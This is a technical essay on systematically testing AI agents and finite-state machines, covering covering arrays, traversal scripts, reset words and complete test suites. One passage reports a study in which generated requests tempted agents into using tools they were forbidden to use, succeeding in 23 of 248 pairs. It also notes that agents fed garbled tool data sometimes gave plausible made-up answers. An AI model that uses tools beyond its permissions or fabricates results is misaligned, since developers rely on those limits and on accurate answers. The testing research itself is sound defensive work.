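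Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering, so some of the extra unstable questions may have appeared because 23 runs gave the model more chances to change its answer. Covering arrays rely on a fault appearing whenever its conditions are present. If an agent fails in 30 percent of runs under some pair of values, a single run misses the fault 70 percent of the time. Running the same row ten times reduces the chance of missing it to about 3 percent, but doing this for every row requires ten times as many runs.

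Without a reliable reset, the order of the tests can also matter. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2023), in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, give the example of a file system. One setting is whether to read or write, and another is whether to start at the beginning of the file or continue from the last position. The fault appears when one test fills the file by writing from the beginning and another then tries to continue writing from the end. Their six-test pairwise array includes both kinds of write but in the wrong order, and swapping the third and fourth tests exposes the fault.

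A series of tests provably contains every sequence of s combinations of t values if and only if it contains s covering arrays of strength t, one after the other. For ten yes/no settings, running the six-test array twice therefore covers all 180² = 32,400 sequences of two pairs of values in 12 tests. However, other tests may come between the two pairs, and one of them may undo the state that the fault needs. Resetting between tests hides any fault that appears only when an agent carries memories or files from one task to another.

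### Continuous settings

Covering arrays need a finite list of values, but settings such as friction, delay or brightness vary continuously. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe the usual remedy, which is to divide the range into classes and assume that if the system works for one value in a class, it works for all of them. A more precise alternative is to assume a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change as the setting changes.

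Suppose that each setting runs from 0 to 1 and that each run has a safety margin m, such as how many metres short of a person a robot stops. A negative margin is a failure. Assume that m changes by at most L × δ when no setting changes by more than δ. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. The tester divides each range into intervals of length h and tests every combination of their midpoints. Any point x in the region then differs from some tested point g by at most h/2 in each setting. If every tested point has a margin of at least Lh/2, it follows that

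m(x) ≥ m(g) − L × h/2 ≥ Lh/2 − Lh/2 = 0,

so the whole region is safe. With L = 4 and h = 0.1, for example, the robot has to stop at least 0.2 metres short in every test. A run in which it stops 0.15 metres short is not a failure, but it leaves a gap in the proof.

The number of tests is (1/h)^k. With h = 0.1, three settings need 1,000 tests and ten settings need 10^10, which would take about 19,000 years at one test per minute. A covering array can't shorten this list because the proof needs a tested point close to every combination of all the settings. If L is defined as a limit on the effect of changing one setting at a time, the effects of ten settings can add up, so the required margin is ten times as large.

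A usable L is hard to find for an agent controlled by a neural network. A tester who has the network's weights can multiply together the largest amplification in each layer to get an upper limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in input. This limit is usually far too high, and it applies only to a single decision. Small differences can build up over a whole run. A difference that grows by 10 percent per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

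A finite L may not exist. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action can switch from braking to accelerating at an exact level of brightness, so the safety margin jumps there. If the agent chooses its actions at random, its average margin may change smoothly, but the tester has to estimate that average at every grid point. Some runs may also be unsafe even when the average is safe.

Running the agent gives only a lower bound on L, just as watching an environment gives only a lower bound on its number of states. L is at least as large as the steepest change between two tested points, but it may be larger. Testing only the extremes doesn't solve this, because an agent that passes there can fail elsewhere. In Wan and Wang's experiment, of the questions where the Qwen models passed all 25 tests at maximum damage, 11 to 14 percent had a failure under some other combination, usually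 one with weaker damage to the picture, the text or both.

The grid guarantee is therefore more useful for a robot with a simple controller and known physics than for a language-model agent. Much of what varies in a language-model agent's environment is text, and there is no agreed unit for the distance between two messages.

### Lists drawn from the agent's tools

The developers' code can provide another finite list. Many systems consist of several agents that hand work to one another, and the code defines which tools each agent may use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, extract this structure from programs built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for such systems. They list every agent that can receive work, every permitted or forbidden pair of agent and tool, and every possible handover.

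For example, an airline's customer-service system has one agent that directs requests, one that answers common questions and one that changes seats. It has two tools, one for looking up answers and one for updating seats, and each belongs to a single agent. The items to test are the three agents, two permitted agent-tool pairs, four forbidden pairs and four handovers, for a total of 13. Ten systems together had 403 items.

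A tester can't set these items directly, because the agent decides which tool to call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write a customer request for each item, without naming the tool or agent, and ran the system to see whether the expected event occurred. If it didn't, the model revised the request, up to a total of five attempts. In one system, an assistant was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent. It answered the first three requests itself and passed the user on only after the fourth, which explicitly allowed it to connect them with someone else.

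The requests triggered 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of the 41 handovers. In the four systems where every tool was at most one handover from the start, the requests triggered all seven permitted tool uses. Tools behind two handovers were harder to reach, as were agents whose roles overlapped. One investment system accounted for 11 of the 20 missed tool uses, many of which were missed because the test program could not call the listed items as ordinary tools.

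For the forbidden pairs, the requests were meant to tempt an agent into using another agent's tool. They succeeded for 23 of 248 pairs, across six of the ten systems. For each of the other 225 pairs, up to five attempts failed, but another might succeed. The agents and the request writer all used GPT-4.1 mini, a model well behind current ones, and each evaluation ran once, so the rates are weak evidence about other agents. Each successful request still shows the developer a specific weakness.

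The list of items is complete by construction, but the tests don't necessarily reach all of them. With a covering array, the tester sets the values and knows before the first run that every pair will occur. The tester using this method learns which items occurred only after the run, and a request that triggered a handover once may not do so again. The tester searches for requests adaptively, then saves them as a fixed suite.

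*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to make such tests repeatable by replacing the language model with prepared responses. The tester can then force a particular tool call every time. This checks the code around the model, but not whether the model would have made that call.

Counting an item as covered once a test reaches it is also a low standard. Bhardwaj's measure of tool coverage, for example, counts a tool as fully covered if the agent called it once with a trivial input. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return garbled data, and the agent sometimes answered with plausible, made-up content. Those runs still passed because the automatic check required only a tool call, a substantial reply, no crash and no leaked error message.

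Testing single calls also misses sequences that are harmful even though each call is harmless on its own. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) has a language model propose realistic chains of tool calls and explain how each could end badly, but there is no guarantee that the model will propose every dangerous chain. A tester can list every chain up to a fixed length, but the list grows quickly as that length increases. Twelve tools make 1,728 chains of three calls and 20,736 chains of four.

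Testers can combine a list of items with a covering array. For the airline system, trying all 13 items in each of the six environments of the ten-setting array takes 78 runs, or 780 if each is done ten times. This tests every item with every pair of settings, as long as the agent triggers the item in all six environments. Testers have to confirm this from the run records.

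## Writing an action script that visits every state

When a test suite only lists environments, the agent may not reach every state in them. To ensure that every state is visited, a tester can run an action script first and then let the agent take over. For combination locks, the script has to try every possible code. Much shorter scripts exist for environments in which every move can be reversed, such as a building whose doors all open from either side.

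### Universal traversal sequences

Suppose a building has n rooms, each with d exits numbered 1 to d in any order. Every passage joins two exits and can be walked in both directions, but its two ends may have different numbers. A universal traversal sequence is a list of exit numbers that leads a walker through every room of any connected building of this kind, however the exits are numbered and wherever the walk begins. Koucký (2003), in *On Traversal Sequences, Exploration Sequences and Completeness of Kolmogorov Random Strings*, credits Stephen Cook with proposing the idea in the late 1970s. Theorists wanted such lists because a program could follow one through a huge network while storing little more than its current position.

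The smallest interesting case has three rooms, each with one exit to each of the others. There are eight ways to number the exits and three rooms to start in, and the script 1, 1, 2 visits every room in all 24 cases. Let A be the starting room and B the room behind its exit 1. From B, exit 1 leads either to the third room, C, or back to A. If it leads back to A, the last move takes A's exit 2, which must lead to C because A's exit 1 leads to B.

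The script 1, 2, 1 fails if exit 2 of room B leads to A, because the walker then goes from A to B, back to A and to B again. No two-move script works, since the second move could lead back to A. A three-move script works exactly when its first and last numbers differ, so four of the eight three-move scripts are universal.

### Why short scripts exist

Aleliunas, Karp, Lipton, Lovász and Rackoff proved in 1979 that there are universal traversal sequences whose length grows only as a fixed power of n. Their argument starts with a walker who chooses each exit at random.

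In the long run, this walker uses all dn exits equally often, so it takes each exit once every dn steps on average. After using an exit from room u to room v, the walker is in v, and by the time it has used that exit again, it has gone back to u and returned to v. A round trip between neighbouring rooms therefore takes at most dn steps on average. Some set of n − 1 passages connects all the rooms, and a tour that uses each of these passages once in each direction visits every room. The average number of steps needed to visit every room is thus at most dn(n − 1), which is less than dn².

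A block of 2dn² random steps misses some room with probability at most 1/2, because otherwise the average time to visit every room would exceed dn². The same bound applies to each new block, wherever the walker starts it, so the probability that some room remains unvisited after k blocks is at most 2^(−k).

The last step is to find a single script that covers every building. Each of the dn exits leads to one of n rooms, and the walk can start in any of n rooms, so there are at most n^(dn+1) combinations of numbered building and starting room. A random script of k blocks fails, on average, in at most n^(dn+1) × 2^(−k) of them. When k is greater than (dn + 1) × log₂ n, this average is below one. The number of failures is a whole number, so at least one script never fails. With the smallest such k, the script's length, k × 2dn², grows in proportion to d²n³ log n.

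For ten rooms with three exits each, there are at most 10^31 combinations. Since 2^103 is slightly more than 10^31, 103 blocks are enough. Each block has 600 steps, which makes 61,800 steps in all.

The table compares such scripts with the method that covers locks, which runs every string of n − 1 actions from a fresh start. Both columns assume four actions.

| States | Actions in a script for two-way moves | Actions in all strings of n − 1 actions |
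|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,800 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 109,600 | 2.4 million |
| 20 | 1.1 million | 5.2 × 10^12 |
| 50 | 22.7 million | 1.6 × 10^31 |

With up to seven states, running every string takes fewer actions, and it also covers environments with one-way moves. With eight or more states, the script for two-way moves is shorter, and it never needs a reset.

The proof doesn't supply the script. With three exits to choose from at each step, the number of possible 61,800-step scripts has about 29,500 digits, so no computer can search through them all. A tester can easily draw one at random, and adding 20 extra blocks reduces the chance that it fails anywhere to less than one in a million, but this doesn't guarantee coverage. To guarantee it by brute force, the tester would have to check the script against up to 10^31 combinations.

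### Which environments qualify

The proof uses the two-way passages only to show that a random walker uses all the exits equally often. This also holds if exactly d moves lead into every state, counting moves that leave the state unchanged, and every state is reachable from every other, so some one-way moves are harmless. The ten-state lock with four actions is far from meeting the first condition, because at least 27 moves lead into its start and only four lead out.

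An environment can also fail even when every move has a return move. An example is a corridor of states with three actions, one leading forward and two leading back. It would pass the saved-copy check, which tries to undo each action. But a random walker drifts back towards the start, and the average time to reach the far end roughly doubles with each extra state. So the tester has to count the moves into each state as well as check that each move can be undone.

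Browsing through folders meets the condition. For example, a folder with three subfolders has four moves out (three down and one up) and four moves in. If some folders have fewer exits than others, the tester can add actions that do nothing. A website with a "home" link on every page doesn't meet the condition, because every page has a move to the same place. The tester can leave that link out of the script if the remaining links are balanced and still connect all the pages.

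### Explicit scripts for rings

Researchers have constructed explicit universal traversal sequences for some simple layouts. *Log-space Constructible Universal Traversal Sequences for Cycles of Length O(n^4.03)* (Koucký, 2001) constructs them for rings of n rooms with two exits each. The length of these scripts grows no faster than n^4.03, compared with n^4.76 for Istrail's earlier construction.

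Koucký numbers the exits 0 and 1 and labels each room with the number of its clockwise exit. If the next number in the script matches the room's label, the walker goes clockwise; otherwise it goes counterclockwise. Suppose the walker enters a row of rooms labelled 1 and the script contains a long series of 1s. The walker crosses the row, steps into the first room labelled 0, and then goes back and forth between that room and the last one labelled 1. Which of these two rooms it ends in depends only on whether the lengths of the row and the series have the same parity. When planning the script, one can therefore treat a row of any length as a row of one or two rooms.

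This and a second simplification reduce the ring to one at most half as long. The method finds a script for the smaller ring and expands it into one for the original. In the simplest version, every halving multiplies the script's length by a factor that grows with n, so the total length grows faster than any fixed power of n. Koucký improves on this by splitting up long rows first, which keeps the factor constant. For example, a factor of 16 per halving gives a total of 16^(log₂ n) = n^4.

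Shorter scripts exist. For rings, the random argument gives scripts of length proportional to n³, and no universal script can grow more slowly than n^1.43. For buildings with three exits per room, the best construction that Koucký listed in 2001 used Nisan's pseudorandom generator, and its scripts grew faster than any fixed power of n.

### Scripts that count from the last door

Koucký introduced exploration sequences, in which each number is how many exits the walker counts forward from the one it entered by. In a room with three exits, a walker that enters by exit 2 and reads 1 leaves by exit 3. If it reads 0, it goes back out by exit 2.

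In a ring, the script 1, 1, 1 and so on leads straight through each room, so it visits all n rooms in n − 1 moves. For three rooms, this takes two moves instead of three. The lower bound of n^1.43 doesn't apply because the walker can now tell which door is behind it.

Exploration sequences are also reversible, a property Braverman (2008) uses in *On ad hoc routing with guaranteed delivery*. The walker retraces its path by turning round and subtracting the same numbers in reverse order. A tester without a reset can use this to return the environment to its starting state.

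The numbers in an exploration sequence are fixed, but the action each number stands for depends on which action would undo the last one. The tester has to know this at every step, and in a simulator can find it by trying the actions on a saved copy. If the same action always undoes a given action, the tester can skip this and turn the sequence into an ordinary action script. This works on a grid that wraps around at its edges, where "left" always undoes "right". It doesn't work on a grid with walls, because moving right into a wall changes nothing, so moving left wouldn't undo it.

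### Reingold's construction

*Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space* (Reingold, 2008) shows how to construct a universal exploration sequence for any n and d without randomness. The method works on graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by edges. It relies on expanders, which are graphs that have few edges per vertex but are so well connected that any two vertices are only about log n steps apart.

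An expander is easy to explore because every vertex is within c log n steps of the start, where n is the number of vertices. If every vertex has D exits, there are D^(c log n) routes of that length, and this number is a fixed power of n. A script that tries each route in turn, walking back to the start after each one, therefore visits every vertex.

A long corridor is far from being an expander. Reingold's method turns any connected graph into one by repeating two operations.

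Powering replaces a graph with its eighth power, in which each edge stands for eight consecutive steps in the old graph. This brings distant vertices closer together but raises the number of exits per vertex from D to D^8.

**The zig-zag product** reduces the number of exits again. It replaces each vertex with a cloud of new vertices, one for each exit, and arranges each cloud as a copy of the same small expander. A move in the new graph consists of a step within a cloud, a step along an old edge to another cloud, and a step within that cloud. The walker chooses only the two steps within clouds, so it has far fewer options than before.

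The zig-zag product makes the graph less well connected, but powering improves the connectivity by more than the product reduces it. Reingold measures connectivity with λ, the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of a random walk's matrix of step probabilities. The larger the gap between λ and 1, the better connected the graph. If the gap is 0.01, the zig-zag product can reduce it to 0.00375 at worst, and taking the eighth power then raises it to about 0.03. After a number of rounds proportional to log n, the graph is an expander. Each edge of the expander corresponds to a specific series of moves in the original graph, and the program records these moves as the script.

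The script's length is at most a fixed power of n, but Reingold doesn't state the exponent and didn't try to optimise the program's speed. Braverman describes the exponent as fairly high. The script is impractical even for a graph with ten vertices. The small expander has D exits per vertex and D^16 vertices, and the method requires D to be at least 4. Each round multiplies the number of vertices by D^16, which is at least 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, and ten vertices need at least seven rounds. The final graph therefore has more than 10^68 vertices, and the script has to try a comparable number of routes.

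The construction is mainly useful in proofs. In *Black Hole Search* (Kaur, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), for example, four mobile programs look for a network node that destroys every visitor. If the programs know the size of the network, the time they need is the length of a universal exploration sequence, which the theorem guarantees is a fixed power of n. Reingold listed as an open problem in 2008 an efficient construction of ordinary action scripts that work under every numbering of the exits.

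### Confirming that a script has visited everything

A tester who can tell the states apart doesn't need a universal script. Braverman's method for sending messages through an unknown network assumes that every node has a unique name. After a walk, it checks whether every neighbour of a visited node has also been visited. If so, the walk has covered everything reachable. Otherwise, the method repeats the walk with a script for a network twice as large, so it needs no bound on n in advance.

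The unique names rule out hidden differences between nodes that look the same, so this is consistent with the earlier point that observation can't give an upper bound on the number of states.

The same check works in a simulator that can save and compare complete states. If a random script has visited ten states and there are three actions, the tester tries each action from each state, which takes 30 trials. If no trial leads to a new state, the script has certainly covered that environment, even if it was only a few hundred steps long. But the tester has to repeat the check for every environment, whereas a proof of universality covers the whole class.

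### Grids with walls

A universal script is much easier to find if the tester knows what the actions do. On a grid of square cells, "up" always means up, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. There are only 50,148 connected shapes of up to ten cells, counting rotated and reflected copies separately, and 482,480 combinations of shape and starting cell. The random argument therefore requires 19 blocks of 800 moves, or 15,200 moves in all. A computer can generate a random script of this length and run it on every combination, which takes at most 7.3 billion simulated moves. If the script fails on any combination, the tester adds more random moves and repeats the check until the script succeeds on all of them, which proves that it works for this class.

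The infinite script of Timperi and colleagues contains every finite string of moves, so it needs no bound on the size of the grid. One way to write it is to count upwards in base 4 (0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and so on) and read the digits as directions. The script covers every finite connected grid, whichever cell the robot starts from. If there is a robot on each cell and all of them follow the same moves, some string of moves takes the first robot through the whole grid. Another string then takes the second robot through the whole grid from wherever it has ended up, and so on for the others. Joined together, these strings make one finite string that covers the grid from every starting cell, and the infinite script contains it somewhere.

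The script may not reach that string for a very long time. The robot has no sensors, so it can't detect when it has finished, and a tester who doesn't know the size of the grid can't tell either. If the tester stops after a million moves, coverage isn't guaranteed for grids that would have taken longer.

Timperi and colleagues simulated robots that had to cross a 100-by-100 grid with obstacles to reach a goal near the opposite corner. The robots took their moves from the base-4 digits of π, which mathematicians believe contain every finite string, although nobody has proved it. In 1,000 trials starting from different points in the digits, the robot took 194,399 moves on average, ranging from 10,549 to 997,595. The average was 79,448 on a second grid and 309,448 in a maze. Moves from an ordinary pseudorandom generator did about as well as π, averaging 197,329 on one of the grids. The script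 that counts upwards, which provably works, was far slower. One run took 11.9 million moves, and the slowest of 1,000 took 179 million.

These figures are for reaching a single goal, which is easier than visiting every cell. One typical run with π had visited 5,548 of the 7,124 free cells when it ended after 47,785 moves. By comparison, the existence proof for two-way moves gives a single script of about 1.5 × 10^14 steps that works for every environment with 7,124 states and four actions. Much of the difference arises because that script must work even for the worst layout and the worst numbering.

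Infinite scripts also work in some continuous spaces. A robot whose steps are too long can't get through a narrow corridor, but the tester doesn't know in advance how short they need to be. Timperi and colleagues solve this with a script that repeatedly returns to each of the step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, for longer each time. They prove that the robot eventually comes within any chosen distance of any goal if the walls are smooth enough. The method can fail in sharp wedges because a robot near the tip may need ever smaller steps to get out.

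If the grid itself is infinite, the argument fails because no finite string can cover it. *Exceptional Graphs for the Random Walk* (Aru, Groenland and colleagues, 2018) asks whether one infinite script can visit every reachable point of every maze within the infinite square lattice infinitely often, and describes the question as wide open. A random script works with probability 1 on any maze fixed in advance, but with probability 1 there is also some maze on which it fails. An opponent can build that maze by waiting until the script first tries to use a passage before deciding whether the passage exists. By allowing moves to the right whenever possible, the opponent can make the walker drift away and visit each point only finitely many times.

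### Handing the environment over to the agent

To test an agent in every state, the tester has to hand control to the agent at each state the script visits. The number of handovers depends on whether the tester can tell the states apart.

The 61,800-step script for ten states passes through 61,801 points, including the start. If the states all look alike, the tester has to hand control to the agent at every point, since any of them might be the only visit to some state. If the tester can identify the states, ten handovers are enough. With 40 agent steps after each handover, as in the Super Mario tests, that is 400 agent steps instead of about 2.5 million. The difference matters a great deal for language-model agents because every agent step requires a model call, while the script's own steps take little compute.

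The agent's actions change the environment, so the tester has to restore the earlier state before continuing with the script. In a simulator, the tester can load a saved copy. Without saved copies, the tester can reset the environment and replay the script up to the next handover. Doing this for all 61,801 handover points takes about 1.9 billion moves in total, but doing it for ten known points takes at most 618,000.

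One handover per state may not be enough for an agent whose behaviour depends on its record of earlier steps. A tester could hand over at several visits to the same state, which a long script provides without added steps, but the theorem guarantees only one visit.

### Reset words for unknown starting states

Universal scripts work from any starting state, but some tests need a particular one. For example, a tester reproducing a failure has to return the environment to the state where the run began. A physical robot or live device may have no saved state to load. A reset word, or synchronizing word, is an action script that always ends in the same state, wherever it starts. If a program can have up to five dialog boxes open and each press of the Escape key closes one, pressing Escape five times is a reset word for the dialog boxes.

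To find a reset word, a tester who knows all the moves can imagine a token on each state and look for a sequence of actions that brings all the tokens to the same state. Each action moves every token at once, and two tokens that land on the same state stay together from then on. Such a sequence exists exactly when every pair of tokens can meet. Szykuła (2026) notes in *Synchronizing Automata* that, for a fixed number of actions, a computer can check this in time proportional to the square of the number of states.

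Every finite connected grid with walls has a reset word. Timperi and colleagues prove this by imagining one robot chasing another. The first takes a shortest route to the second robot's cell, while the second makes the same moves. The first never hits a wall, because it follows an open route. The second eventually hits one, since otherwise both would keep moving in the same direction and leave the grid. Each collision shortens the first robot's next route, until the two meet.

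Reset words can be long. Suppose four states form a ring, where action *a* moves each state to the next and action *b* moves state 4 to state 1 but leaves the others unchanged. If every state starts with a token, *b* merges the tokens on states 4 and 1, leaving tokens on 1, 2 and 3. Three uses of *a* then put a token back on state 4, so the next *b* merges two more. The shortest reset word is *b aaa b aaa b*, which has nine actions. The same design with n states needs (n − 1)² actions.

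The Černý conjecture holds that this is the worst case, meaning that every n-state environment with a reset word has one of at most (n − 1)² actions. Szykuła's August 2026 survey lists the conjecture as open, and *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau and Rystsov, 2026) still treated it as open in November. The best proven bound grows as about 0.1654n³, only slightly better than the older bound of (n³ − n)/6 − 1. For 100 states, the older bound is 166,649 actions, and the conjecture would reduce it to 9,801.

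Kari proved the Černý conjecture for machines with the same number of moves into every state, which are the balanced environments in which short traversal scripts exist. *Certificates for short extending words in a finite automaton* (2026) builds on this result. *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent* (2026) concerns another special case, in which repeating one particular action always leads into the same cycle.

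Typical reset words are much shorter than the worst case. Szykuła reports a recent proof that a random machine with n states and two actions almost always has a reset word whose length grows no faster than √n × log n. Experiments on machines with up to 10,000 states suggest the true growth is closer to √n. Finding the shortest reset word is hard in general, but a tester can usually use a longer one.

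One reset word can also work for a whole class. Fernau and Rystsov show that if one script resets machine A and another resets machine B, running the first and then the second resets both. The first script puts A in a known state, and the second moves it to another known state. B may be in any state after the first script, but the second resets it. For the 50,148 grid shapes of up to ten cells, the older bound gives at most 164 moves per shape, so a single script of at most 8.2 million moves resets them all. The agent ends in a fixed cell for each shape, but the tester has to know the shape to know which cell.

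Some environments have no reset word. On a grid that wraps around at its edges and has no walls, two robots that start in different cells and make the same moves always stay the same distance apart, so they never end up in the same cell. More generally, an environment has no reset word if no action leads from two different states to the same one. The tester then has to work out the current state from observations, using what Timperi and colleagues call a homing sequence.

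## Testing the agent as a machine with a bounded number of states

With action scripts, the environment is the unknown. The tester can instead play the environment and test the agent as the unknown machine, comparing its actions with those of a specification machine. The agent's inputs are observations, such as "payment declined", and its outputs are actions, such as asking for another card. Its state is everything it carries over from one step to the next. Here, n is the number of states in the specification machine and d is the number of different inputs.

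According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, a system that passes a complete test suite and has no more states than the specification gives the same outputs as the specification on all of the infinitely many possible input sequences. The size of the suite grows only as a fixed power of n.

### What the tester has to assume

Lee and Yannakakis assume that the specification machine is complete and that any two of its states respond differently to at least one input sequence. The tester can merge states that respond identically to every sequence. The other assumptions concern the agent.

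The agent has to be deterministic, because the suite treats one response as proof of what the agent always does in that situation. An agent that responds correctly nine times in ten could pass by luck.

The agent also has to stay the same throughout the test, because the suite combines results from many runs to describe a single machine. If the provider updates the model halfway through, or the agent learns from the tests, the early and later runs come from different machines.

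A reliable reset lets the tester return the agent to the same state and try a different input there. Several tests therefore begin with the same inputs, and their results can be combined only if every test starts from the same initial state.

Finally, the agent can have at most m states, because no finite suite is complete without such a limit. In the simplest case, m equals n, so a fault can change the agent's outputs or send it to the wrong state but cannot add states.

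### Reach, apply, identify

Vasilevskii and Chow published the standard method independently, in 1973 and 1978. It has three steps:

1. For each state of the specification machine, find a short input sequence that reaches it from the start.
2. In each state, apply each input and check the output.
3. After each of these moves, identify the state that the agent has reached.

Identifying the agent's state takes extra inputs because the tester sees only outputs. A separating sequence is an input sequence that produces different outputs from two given states, so the observed output rules out at least one of them.

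The three-state machine from Lee and Yannakakis shows how this works.

| State | Output on *a* | Next state on *a* | Output on *b* | Next state on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The tester reaches state 1 with a reset, state 2 with *b* and state 3 with *bb*. Input *a* is enough to identify state 2, since only state 2 outputs 1 on *a*. States 1 and 3 both output 0 on *a*, so the tester also needs *b* to tell them apart: state 1 outputs 1 and state 3 outputs 0. The tester tries *a* and *b* in separate tests because the first input might change the state of a faulty agent.

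Some of the resulting tests are the beginnings of others. Without those, seven remain, each starting from a reset.

| Test | Correct outputs | Moves whose destination it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 00 | *a* in state 1 |
| *ab* | 01 | *a* in state 1 |
| *baa* | 111 | *b* in state 1, *a* in state 2 |
| *bbaa* | 1100 | *b* in state 2, *a* in state 3 |
| *bbab* | 1100 | *a* in state 3 |
| *bbba* | 1100 | *b* in state 2, *b* in state 3 |
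| *bbbb* | 1101 | *b* in state 3 |

These tests have 23 inputs in all. A machine with three states, two inputs and two outputs has six moves, each with three possible destinations and two possible outputs, so there are 6^6 = 46,656 such machines. Two of them are the correct machine and the same machine with the names of states 2 and 3 swapped. Each of the other 46,654 fails at least one test.

The proof depends on counting states. If the agent passes, the states it reaches after the reset, after *b* and after *bb* respond to *a* and *b* in three different ways, so they are three different states. The agent has at most three states, so it has no others. Any state reached in a later test that responds like state 1 must therefore be state 1.

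This argument fails if the agent can have a fourth state. Suppose that *bbb* leads to an extra state that outputs 0 on *a* and 1 on *b*, like state 1, but moves to state 1 instead of state 2 on *b*. This agent passes all seven tests. The fault first appears on *bbbba*, where the agent outputs 11010 instead of 11011.

### Why trying every move once is not enough

A shorter test tries each of the six moves once and checks only the outputs. The sequence *ababab* does this, and the correct output is 011100. This tour detects any single wrong output, but it can miss a wrong destination. If *b* wrongly leads from state 3 back to state 3, the tour misses the fault because it ends on that move, before any later output can reveal the state reached. The test *bbbb* detects the fault because the faulty agent outputs 1100 instead of 1101.

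A second round of the tour would also expose that fault. But the following machine gives the correct outputs however often the tester repeats the tour.

| State | Output on *a* | Next state on *a* | Output on *b* | Next state on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Every output in this table matches the specification, but four of the six destinations are wrong. The tour takes the machine through states 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3 and back to 1, with outputs 011100 each time. The two-input test *aa* reveals the fault because the machine outputs 01 instead of 00.

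Even so, testers often settle for a tour of the machine's moves. Lee and Yannakakis explain that software with variables typically has hundreds of thousands of states, which makes complete testing impossible, so testers try to run every move at least once. A checklist of an agent's tools and handovers sets the same standard, since it requires only that each one be used at least once.

A tour is enough if the tester can read the agent's full state at every step. Let *s* be a request for the current state, which Lee and Yannakakis call a status message. The sequence *sasbsasbsasbs* checks every output and destination in 13 inputs, with no further resets. If the status message itself might be faulty, the tester repeats it immediately, once in each state, which brings the total to 16 inputs.

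A distinguishing sequence is a fixed input sequence to which every state responds differently. For the three-state machine, *ab* is one. Like a status message, it identifies the machine's state, but it also changes that state. Some machines have no distinguishing sequence, and for others the shortest may be exponentially long, so the general method uses several separating sequences.

A checking sequence is a single input sequence that exposes every faulty machine with at most n states. Joining the seven tests with resets gives a checking sequence of 30 inputs, counting the resets. Checking sequences also exist for machines without a reset, but they are harder to construct.

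### What the guarantee costs

The specification machine has dn moves. A machine with n states needs at most n − 1 separating sequences, each with at most n − 1 inputs. Each test takes up to n − 1 inputs to reach a state, one for the move and up to n − 1 for a separating sequence, so the total is at most about 2dn³ inputs. Vasilevskii proved that some specification machines with a reliable reset need a number of inputs proportional to dn³, so no method can improve on this growth in the worst case.

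This is far less than the d^(n−1) strings needed to open every combination lock. An agent with at most n states can't contain a hidden lock, because it needs all n states to reproduce the specified behaviour. With k extra states, it can behave as specified until it receives a particular code of k inputs, then misbehave on the next input. The tester then has to try every string of up to k + 1 inputs in each state, rather than just each input on its own, which makes the suite about d^k times as large.

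For the three-state machine, allowing one extra state increases the suite from seven tests with 23 inputs in total to 13 tests with 56 inputs. One of the new tests, *bbbba*, exposes the four-state agent described above. For larger machines, the table shows n³ × d^(k+1), without the constant factor.

| Specification machine | No extra states | 1 extra | 2 extra | 5 extra | 10 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
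| 10 states, 4 inputs | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 4.1 million | 4.2 × 10^9 |
| 50 states, 10 inputs | 1.25 million | 12.5 million | 125 million | 1.25 × 10^11 | 1.25 × 10^16 |
| 100 states, 20 inputs | 20 million | 400 million | 8 × 10^9 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^20 |

At one input per second, the smallest suite in the table takes just over an hour to run. With ten extra states, the suite for the same specification takes about 133 years.

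States in the specification add much less testing than unexplained extra states. With 20 inputs, going from 10 to 100 specified states multiplies the total by 1,000, while allowing five extra states multiplies it by 3.2 million. If the tester knows that the agent remembers something, such as whether the customer has already complained, writing this into the specification requires less testing than allowing for it as extra states.

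### Shorter suites

Vasilevskii and Chow's original method applies the same separating sequences after every move. The seven tests above save some work by checking state 2 with *a* alone. *SPYH-method* (Soucha and Bogdanov, 2018) describes three methods that save more.

The H-method chooses separating sequences while it builds the suite, giving priority to those that existing tests already partly contain. The SPY-method uses input sequences that provably lead to the same state. A check needed after one of these sequences can be run after another instead, so the method can often extend an existing test rather than start a new one, which saves a reset and the inputs needed to reach the state again. The SPYH-method combines both ideas.

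A coin (*c*) unlocks the turnstile and a push (*p*) locks it again. If the real device may have one extra state, the original method gives six tests with 22 inputs in total: *cccp*, *ccpp*, *cpcp*, *cppp*, *pcp* and *ppp*. So does the H-method, in number of tests and inputs. Pushing the locked bar changes nothing, so *cp* and *pcp* lead to the same state. SPYH therefore adds a check needed after *cp* to the end of *pcp*. The resulting test, *pcpcp*, replaces both *cpcp* and *pcp*, which leaves five tests with 20 inputs. The SPY-method gives a suite of the same size.

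Soucha and Bogdanov also compared six methods on 3,400 random machines with 10 to 1,000 states, five inputs and five outputs. SPYH produced the fewest tests and inputs. It took less than two seconds to build a suite for a machine with 1,000 states and no extra states. The suites grew in proportion to n, much more slowly than the worst case of n³. Random machines are an easy case, because two randomly chosen states usually respond differently within a few inputs. But each extra state still made the suites five times as large, which is the factor d in the worst-case formula.

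### Extra states close to common scenarios

The shorter suites are practical only if k is small. Vaandrager and Melse consider this assumption unrealistic because one forgotten yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. For a specification with 55 states and 13 inputs, one such variable could add 55 states and make the suite about 10^61 times as large.

Chow defended the assumption by arguing that developers may have analysed the specification and design carefully. Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse point out in *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (2024) that this argument relies on knowledge of how the system works inside.

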